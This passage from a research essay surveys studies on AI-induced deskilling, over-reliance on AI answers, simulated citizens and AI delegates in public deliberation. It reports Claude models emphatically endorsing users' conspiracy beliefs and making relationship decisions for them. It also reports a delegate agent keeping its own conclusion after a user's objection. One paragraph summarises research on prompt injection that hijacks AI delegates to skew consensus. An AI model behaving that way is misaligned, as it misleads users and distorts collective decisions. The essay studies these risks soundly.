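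Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results are compatible, because a loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors had stopped, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Japanese results count against this explanation, since doctors there kept detecting adenomas without AI while their centre continued to use it. Alternatively, AI may not have helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it.

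The Norwegian study also has too few doctors to be conclusive, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. But its results for the experienced doctors are precise enough to exclude a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate. Their odds of finding a polyp after using AI were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI erodes an established medical skill is therefore still weak.

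### Learning with AI

Experiments with learners have produced more evidence of harm. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). It covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a version that gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers.

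Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems, then did about as well on the test as pupils without AI. Neither group therefore learned anything extra from AI, despite the large gains in practice.

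This was a large randomised experiment in real classrooms, but it covered one school and a small part of one subject. It also did not isolate the effect of giving pupils answers. The 2023 chatbot often got the mathematics wrong, whereas the tutoring version could draw on material that teachers had supplied, so some pupils may have done badly because they copied wrong solutions.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. In a final session, nine people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and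 their connectivity was still relatively weak.

The study shows little about judgement, despite its fame. Nine people are too few to support a conclusion about lasting effects. Brain connectivity indicates how someone is working on a task, not how well they reason. People can also be expected to remember less of a text they did not write.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, some with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solutions, so its mistakes cannot explain the results. They then took the AI away without warning and set everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for a wrong answer, so a skip meant they had decided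 not to try.

| Task | People analysed | Solved unaided, after using AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass that test by copying. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect for one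 person. The difference in skipping in this experiment could be due to chance.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but its three easy fraction problems were a poor measure of conscientiousness. Participants also chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it did best, at 89%, which suggests that differences between the people explain part of the pattern.

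Differences in practice can explain much of the gap, without anyone having lost an ability they once had. The people without AI had just practised on eleven fraction problems, while many of those with AI had practised on hardly any. Motivation may matter too, since pay did not depend on correct answers and some people may have been annoyed to lose their assistant. Liu and colleagues propose that AI changes how long people think a task should take, so working alone starts to feel like more trouble than before. If so, each delegated task would make the next one more tempting to delegate. But the researchers tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over months.

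Other experiments from 2026 had mixed results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that people who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it, and those with less education did slightly better. But the follow-up came straight after the main task and did not require people to apply the same skills to new work, so the researchers avoid calling the gain learning. A person could do well on the follow-up by remembering what the AI had said.

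*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a remedy, giving participants feedback on how they had been using AI and what that meant for their own practice. On a later test without AI, they scored close to people who had never had it. As in the Turkish tutoring group, a better design prevented the harm but did not leave learners better off than ordinary practice. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, are more hopeful, citing other research in which purpose-built AI tutors substantially improved learning. They also read 49 essays by pupils at three schools in Switzerland. Just over half of the pupils described AI they thought would support their thinking, for example by asking questions and withholding the solution. The essays record only opinions, though, and the same pupils might still ask AI for the answer when a deadline is near.

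Teachers and managers can easily miss such a failure to learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. When the researchers predicted final-phase scores from middle-phase scores, they overestimated the people who had used AI and underestimated those who had not. Because participants decided whether to request AI, the study does not prove that AI held them back, but it does show that people's work with AI is a poor guide to what they could do without it. A firm that promotes junior staff based on such work could end up with senior staff who cannot tell when the AI is wrong.

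Teachers may also hand over some of their work to AI. Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, later studied 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. FutureEd reports that the draft is titled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu suspects that teachers used AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input, and that the materials were not good enough. If that is right, pupils can learn less because their teachers use AI, even if they don't use it themselves.

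### Accepting AI's mistakes

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested whether people scrutinise AI's answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they call the failure to do so "cognitive surrender". They used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

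In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People consulted it more than half the time. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback improved performance overall, but a faulty assistant still made people less accurate.

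The experiments show that people often miss an assistant's mistakes, even on puzzles that some of them would have solved alone. It is less clear that trusting the assistant was foolish. By 2026, the chatbots participants knew from everyday life rarely failed on such puzzles, and nobody warned participants that this one would. If the accuracy gained from the assistant's right answers and lost from its wrong ones stayed the same at other error rates, having the assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. For someone who wants correct answers with little effort, deferring to a usually reliable assistant makes sense.

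Relying on the AI makes less sense for someone whose job is to check it. In the insurance example, the adjuster earns her £10 only on the claims the AI gets wrong, and Shaw and Nave found that people did worse in such cases than they would have done alone. An organisation that wants a real check might have to ask her to decide some claims before she sees the AI's answer, which would give up part of the saving.

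*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to test whether people and AI do better together than alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as judging whether a review was fake, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of gains.

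The results depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it, whereas people who are worse than the AI overrule it when it is right.

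These experiments predate today's models, so their averages are weak evidence of how well people work with AI in late 2026. But if the pattern persists, it would support the displacement argument's premise that incentives favour AI substitutes. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, there will be more tasks in which a person makes the result less accurate, and an organisation will then have a reason to remove her even if she costs nothing. This assumes that the organisation knows whether the person or the AI is better and that everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. An insurer can find out by auditing its claims, but a council deciding whether to build homes on a field has no agreed right answer to check against.

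### Evidence that people and AI work well together

Recent medical trials show that combining doctors with AI can succeed in practice. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for American veterans. Adenoma detection rates rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not. By contrast, the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, so the same kind of tool can help some experts and not others.

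The best-known success is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In screening with AI, software first estimated each woman's risk. Then, with the software's help, one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

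For the women screened, this is a good example of augmentation, because a radiologist still examined every scan, decided whether to call the patient back, and missed fewer cancers. But the software also replaced the second reader for most women. Interim results showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. A hospital could use that time for more difficult cases, or it could employ fewer radiologists, which would leave fewer people practising the skill.

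The trial did not test how the radiologists would perform if the software failed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Doctors could get better results with AI even as their skills without it weakened, and a hospital that measured only the results with AI would have no reason to change how it used the software. Patients would still be better off as long as the software worked.

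### What 1.5 million conversations show

Most experiments use tasks with a correct answer. People also ask chatbots whether to leave a partner or confront a relative, questions that come closer to human judgement in the full sense. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. Douglas and Duvenaud had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

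The study defines situational disempowerment in three parts and illustrates them with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might leave her with a false belief, such as that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into a value judgement that is not her own, such as ranking economic needs above wildlife. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest, but ask AI to write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment does not reflect her position, her action is out of line with her values.

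Researchers who read a transcript seldom know what the user values or what she did afterwards. The study therefore mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A visit to the doctor has such potential too, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that position.

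Severe cases were rare. In its own summary, Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. The researchers calculate that, if the same rate applied, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Mild cases of each kind were more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

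In some of the severe cases, users claimed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them, and Claude agreed emphatically over dozens of exchanges. In others, Claude called a partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a courtship and told the user how long to wait before sending each one. Users usually asked for these judgments or messages and rarely objected to them, and Claude seldom forced its opinions on anyone.

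The study found fewer signs of actual harm. About 0.048% of conversations contained evidence that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no distortion of value judgements. They think all these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so, and people who have adopted a false belief do not know it is false.

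Claude models did the classifying, so the rates depend on their accuracy. Over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a rating of "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe". The rates are best read as orders of magnitude.

To look for a trend, the researchers turned to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Several things could explain this:

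- People may have brought more personal problems to Claude. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.
- Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were in distress, or more distressed people may have started leaving ratings.
- As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users had fewer of them to report, so troubling conversations may have made up a larger share of the rated ones.
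- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the sharp increase. But the rate climbed over several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

The researchers could not separate these causes. Since people choose which conversations to rate, the trend may not hold for Claude users in general.

Users gave more approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation. Approval fell below average once users had acted against their own values, but those who had acted on false beliefs continued to approve. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make this problem worse, and users would have little reason to complain.

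Anthropic's training does not appear to go that far. The researchers tested one of its preference models, which score possible answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and let the model pick the best. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as an answer picked at random, so its scores did little to encourage or discourage such replies.

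Two limits of the study matter for the displacement argument. It analyses each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether someone's judgement weakens over months of use, and it does not measure how much influence people have on society. The study also does not count every lost skill as disempowerment. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is deskilled, but she still knows where she is and can go where she wants. On this view, deskilling disempowers people only when they need the lost skill to see the world accurately, recognise what matters to them or act on it.

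### Does individual capacity shrink?

The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is stronger than the evidence that it takes away a skill they already have. Pupils who got answers from a chatbot learned less than pupils who practised, whereas only one study, which is disputed, found a decline among experienced doctors. A paper on medical training cited by Liu and colleagues calls the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". If judgement is lost mainly in this way, the loss will be slow, because a profession will keep its judgement until the people who trained without AI retire. Tests on today's experts would then find little wrong even if the premise were true. People who started work after 2023 are therefore the most important group to watch, and it matters a great deal whether firms still hire them and let them do the difficult parts of the work.

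The results also suggest that the loss is avoidable. Learners who received hints, or feedback on their use of AI, did about as well as those who had no AI. But most participants in Liu and colleagues' study chose to ask for answers, and Claude's users tend to approve of conversations in which they hand over their decisions. A company whose AI withholds answers may therefore lose customers to one whose AI provides them. Schools are in a better position because they can choose their pupils' software and test pupils without it.

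None of the experiments tests how well people weigh facts against values. Researchers found fractions and polyps convenient to study because there is a correct answer. Someone who gets less practice at deciding whether to keep a field or build homes on it might get worse at that too, but this is an extrapolation. People may be less willing to hand over decisions about values to AI than arithmetic, or more willing, since no test will ever show them that they decided badly.

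Shaw and Nave's participants accepted answers they could have corrected, so they gave up their part in a decision without becoming any less capable. The displacement argument therefore does not depend on deskilling. Deskilling mainly affects how hard displacement would be to reverse. If a council's officers had learned the job by approving recommendations, the council could not simply switch off the software, because it would first have to find someone able to train the officers.

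## Can simulated citizens and AI delegates stand in for people?

A council that wants residents' views on a housing plan could use software to simulate them. A simulated citizen, or digital twin, is a language model set up to answer as a particular person or group would. An AI delegate argues, bargains or votes on someone's behalf. How much influence residents keep depends partly on how closely the software's answers match their own, and researchers can measure that match.

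### Building and checking a simulated citizen

The simplest method is to describe someone in a prompt, such as a 45-year-old conservative nurse in Ohio, and ask the model to answer a survey question as she would. Researchers can add her earlier survey answers or an interview transcript to the prompt. They can also fine-tune the model, adjusting its internal parameters by training it on many people's answers or votes. To check the result, they hold back some of her answers and count how often the model predicts them correctly.

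The score means little without two comparisons. Guessing that each person chose the most popular answer is often right, so a useful model has to do better than that. People also change their answers from one week to the next, so even an excellent model of the nurse would not match every answer the nurse gives.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, and answered the test questions again two weeks later. In the study's November 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

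| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a smaller fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The same people's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than always guessing the most popular answer. With both the interview and the survey, Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Deleting four-fifths of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%, so much of the interview was unnecessary. But the richer information did not help predict what people did in games played for real money. What people say about themselves may predict their opinions better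 than it predicts their actions when something is at stake.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with nearly 1,800 Americans, who had each already answered more than 500 questions, and their digital twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20, and it was lower on political topics. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only a person's demographics scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734.

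Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, an older model, but several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. A more likely reason for the difference is that their questions were less closely related to the data used to build the twins. Park and colleagues predicted some answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, although they removed overlapping questions. A dispute over a particular field is closer to what Peng and colleagues tested, because residents' earlier answers may be of little use in predicting their views on it.

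### Predicting political choices

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a software agent to help them take part in far more decisions than they have time for. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test of the idea. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from their demographics and political leaning.

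The best model, Llama 2, correctly predicted 76.7% of choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. In most comparisons, the models also did better than simply assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's policies. Some models were unreliable because they often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

The models helped more with estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular each policy was among all 267. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%. With a larger sample, a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. These estimates cover only the volunteers, who were not representative of Brazil.

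### Errors that do not cancel out

Small errors by individual twins hardly matter to a council that needs only the total, as long as the errors are random. Suppose 52% of a town wants to keep a field and every resident has a delegate. If one delegate in ten votes the wrong way at random, the field wins with 51.6%. But if the errors occur only among delegates for residents who want the field, again one in ten, the field gets 46.8% and loses, even though only about one in twenty of all delegates has voted wrongly.

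There is good evidence that simulations are more accurate for some groups than others. All six of Gudiño and colleagues' models were more accurate for liberals than conservatives and for graduates than non-graduates, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the correlation between a fine-tuned simulator's answers and real ones was 0.37 overall but only 0.17 among conservatives. The correlation was also below 0.37 among liberals and among independents, which suggests that the simulator distinguished between people largely by their politics.

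A model can even get the direction of a difference wrong. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a test where researchers recorded their predictions before surveying real people. The model predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents. The real difference was small and in the opposite direction, perhaps because the groups differed in access to air conditioning. The model also missed a large difference between city and county residents. A planner who relied on the model would have misjudged both ventilation and street noise.

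Giving the model richer information about people reduces some of these gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, demographic prompts produced a gap of 7.9 percentage points between the ideological groups that the model predicted best and worst. With interviews and surveys, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently people in these groups answered the questions. The gap between racial groups did not shrink in the same way, and with interviews alone it grew.

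Simulated people are also too alike. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins varied less than real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, answers simulated from demographics had 70% of the real spread, and those simulated from interviews and surveys had 87%. The simulated people's opinions also followed their ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.57 for simulations based on demographics and 0.38 for those based on interviews and surveys, compared with 0.26 for the real participants. A council using such a model might see two hostile camps in a town where many residents hold a mixture of views, and could miss a compromise those residents would accept.

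Accurate averages can hide these faults. The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) cites a comparison in which simulated averages were fairly close to the real ones, but 48% of the estimated relationships between people's characteristics and their answers differed significantly from those in the human data. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a recent test in which an ordinary statistical method with no language model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

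*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, tests whether a model preserves the variety in a group's opinions. It asks the model to predict how the group's answers will divide. For example, the model might be told that 70% of young urban American women find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable, then asked how many would say the same about a chatbot. The organisation compares the prediction with real answers from its international surveys. A model scores badly if it gives only the majority view, or if it works well for some groups and poorly for others. The design is sensible, but the announcement contains no accuracy scores, and Agnew, the organisation's research director, says the work is at an early stage.

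### How AI representatives deliberate on Habermolt

A survey twin answers questions that someone else has chosen. Habermolt, a public website, lets AI agents take part in a discussion for their users. Low and colleagues built it and reported on its first users in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. A user chats with an agent, which saves what it learns about the user's values in a text file called its memory.
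2. At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient.
3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences for the user. Its instructions forbid it to hedge or give both sides.
4. It reads the other agents' opinions and may propose a statement that the whole group could support.
5. It ranks all the proposed statements. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every rival wins, and the method has a further rule for cases where none does.
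6. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking, recalculates the winner and lets the agents adjust their rankings later.

People supply the agent's source material and can correct anything it writes. They can also send it to a particular discussion, and it will first interview them about the subject. Each week the site emails them the recent action by the agent that another model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Otherwise they may not know which discussions their agent has joined.

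Agents' opinions were more alike when written from memory (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than when written after an interview with the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users willing to sit through one may have had more distinctive views to begin with. Still, the simplest explanation is that the model filled gaps in its knowledge of the user with its own usual answer.

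Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may not have read what their agents wrote. The few corrections suggest that some opinions did not match their users' views. One user changed AI's role from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another could not understand the opinion written in their name. A third objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes in future, so an agent that writes often can leave many opinions in place that its user would reject.

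Low and colleagues also compared the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods. Two AI judges rated the site's statements the most representative but found them vague, with average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a government could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed sharply about whether they represented the group. The judges based all their verdicts on the agents' records of users' opinions, and nobody asked the users themselves.

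### When everyone has their own agent

Even a delegate with complete information about what its user wants has to deal with other people's delegates. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements across 77 scenarios. In one, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In the other, a single coordinator agent served everyone. The users wanted different things from a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments, but useful compromises were available.

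Separate agents generally produced worse results for the group than the coordinator did. When researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four users to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In group food orders and bookings, a user might ask to have only a side dish, or to pay extra so that others could pay less. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often completed the order before the message arrived.

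Most of these failures had a remedy. Of the Opus 5 teams that had failed, 73% succeeded when the software blocked agents from checking out with unread messages, compared with 46% when they simply tried again. At the clinic, clearer rules about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Having a leader helped with the computing budget but made little difference to group orders.

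None of the tasks was political, and the researchers could identify the best outcome, whereas residents disagree about what the best housing plan would be. The coordinator's advantage also offers little reassurance to anyone worried about displacement, because a single agent that weighs everyone's wishes and decides for them would replace the council. The more useful lesson is that delegates, like people, need rules of procedure. Whoever writes those rules gains influence over every delegate.

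Similarity between agents causes problems here too. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Groups made up of Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same arbitrary number and rose to 7.3 when each saw a different one. The overall mix of choices hardly changed, but the choices were better spread within each group. Haiku, another model, made the same choice whatever it saw.

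Outsiders can also manipulate AI delegates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies "prompt injection", which hides instructions to the AI inside an ordinary-looking contribution. Using opinions from a British deliberation experiment, it examines how such text could amplify one side, suppress another or redirect the consensus. A resident may recognise that a speech is manipulative, but if thousands of delegates run on the same model, a trick that works on one may work on all of them.

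### Would delegates keep people in charge?

Despite their warnings about AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep pace with the competition that is pushing people out. For example, if a property developer's AI system produces 400 pages of evidence the week before a planning hearing, a resident with a job and two children cannot read it all, but her delegate can read it and draft a reply by morning.

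*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes much further and proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on each proposed law. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their delegate and could vote themselves when they wished. Lavi accepts that public opinion can be manipulated or irresponsible, and would use a constitution to limit how easily some decisions could be made. She thinks the most serious obstacle is that the leaders who set up the system would have to surrender their own power to it.

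Her answer on privacy is less convincing. She suggests that people might no longer need a secret ballot once power is widely shared. But a delegate good enough to vote on someone's behalf holds a detailed record of that person's politics, and sharing power would not stop an employer, a violent partner or a later government from using it.

The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people building AI, objects to the whole approach. *Politics Cannot be Simulated*, an essay from the institute, centres on the distinction between collecting people's preferences and forming citizens. Citizens in ancient Athens debated war and taxes in the assembly, served on the council by lot and sat on juries. Professional administrators would have been quicker, but the citizens would not have learned to govern. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of 1830s America, valued juries for a similar reason,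 although he thought judges made fewer legal errors. On this view, even a perfectly accurate AI delegate would deprive its user of something, because people do not become responsible when software takes responsibility for them.

The history supports the essay's argument less than it needs to. Athens excluded women, slaves and foreigners, and its citizens, though practised in self-government, voted to slaughter the population of Mytilene, as the essay mentions. The essay offers no evidence that taking part makes modern citizens better judges, and it admits that today's democracies give most people little chance to govern anything. An AI delegate takes away less civic practice when it speaks for a resident who would otherwise have said nothing than when it replaces someone who regularly attends council meetings.

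Hardly any of Habermolt's users made corrections, which is a greater difficulty for the defenders. People keep their influence through a delegate only if its votes change when their wishes do. A delegate that relies on last year's interview votes for last year's wishes unless its user notices and corrects it. Frequent interviews would help, but they would take up some of the time that delegates are supposed to save.

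The two sides disagree less about AI that helps people take part. The Cosmos Institute accepts tools that translate a planning document into plain language or help residents find one another. The resident with 400 pages to read could therefore ask her AI delegate for a summary and then speak at the hearing herself. That would satisfy the critics, but it works only while hearings move at a speed people can follow.

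### Designing a consultation or replacing it

A more modest use of simulated citizens is to prepare a consultation with real ones. In *Digital Homunculi*, the political scientist Špecián points out that experiments in public deliberation often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take years, so reformers rarely test their ideas properly. He proposes trying many designs on simulated people first, though he also thinks synthetic data could sometimes replace studies with human participants. *A replica for our democracies?* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using digital twins to compare ways of choosing participants, running discussions and reaching decisions.

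The evidence on accuracy supports this use better than it supports replacement. In the test where the model got the open windows wrong, its ranking of 22 possible survey questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking. That gives a rough idea of which questions will draw high or low answers on average, but not of which ones will divide residents, because the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than real people did. To rank the questions by how much people disagreed, the researchers had to fine-tune the model on an earlier round of the survey. If a council uses the model only to choose what to ask, an error wastes a question, and the council can see the mistake in residents' real answers. It would have no real answers to check against if simulated ones replaced the consultation.

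Using simulated residents to prepare a survey can still do harm. If they never mention flooding, the council may leave it out of the questionnaire, and real residents will find it harder to raise. An open question at the end would be a simple safeguard. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, proposes quality checks that an organisation could run at this early stage without paying for a full survey.

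eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) warns that simulated opinion could crowd out real consultation simply because it is quicker and cheaper. A council that has already paid for a convincing simulation will be tempted to skip the real consultation when money is short. The safeguards eWEEK lists include a ban on using simulations in place of consultations required by law, and a right for communities to see and correct how a model represents them.

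### Tests that each side could accept

Defenders of AI delegates say the delegates are faithful to their users, and should therefore accept a test of this. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests testing whether people can distinguish a delegate's choices from those they would have made themselves. But in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people readily adopted an AI system's answers, so a person shown a plausible vote might wrongly accept it as her own. In a stricter test, the delegate would cast a sealed vote on a new local question. Its user would then read the evidence, discuss it with neighbours and vote without seeing the delegate's choice. Researchers could compare the two votes, check whether the errors favoured one side or fell on particular groups, and judge the delegates' accuracy against how consistent people are with themselves. A delegate that matched people's first reactions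 but not the opinions they reached after discussion would be unsuitable for decisions where discussion matters.

Critics' claim that delegation weakens citizens can also be tested. A city could offer AI delegates to a random half of the residents who volunteered for a trial. After two years, researchers could compare how often each group attended meetings, how well they could state their opponents' best argument, and how many noticed an error planted in a summary of a local plan. If residents with delegates did worse, defenders would have to admit a harm that accuracy scores don't measure. Critics would have to give up their claim if those residents did as well or better, though they could still hold that governing oneself is valuable whatever its effects, which no experiment would settle.

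## Can AI help groups of people reason better?

Besides arguing in people's place as a delegate, AI can help people argue for themselves. The displacement argument is weaker if tools that do this improve collective reasoning and institutions adopt them. Each condition needs its own evidence, since a tool can do well in experiments without any institution adopting it.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known tool of this kind takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under fair conditions would come to agree. Google DeepMind built it to act like a mediator who talks to each side in private and then proposes words that everyone might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. On a question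 such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
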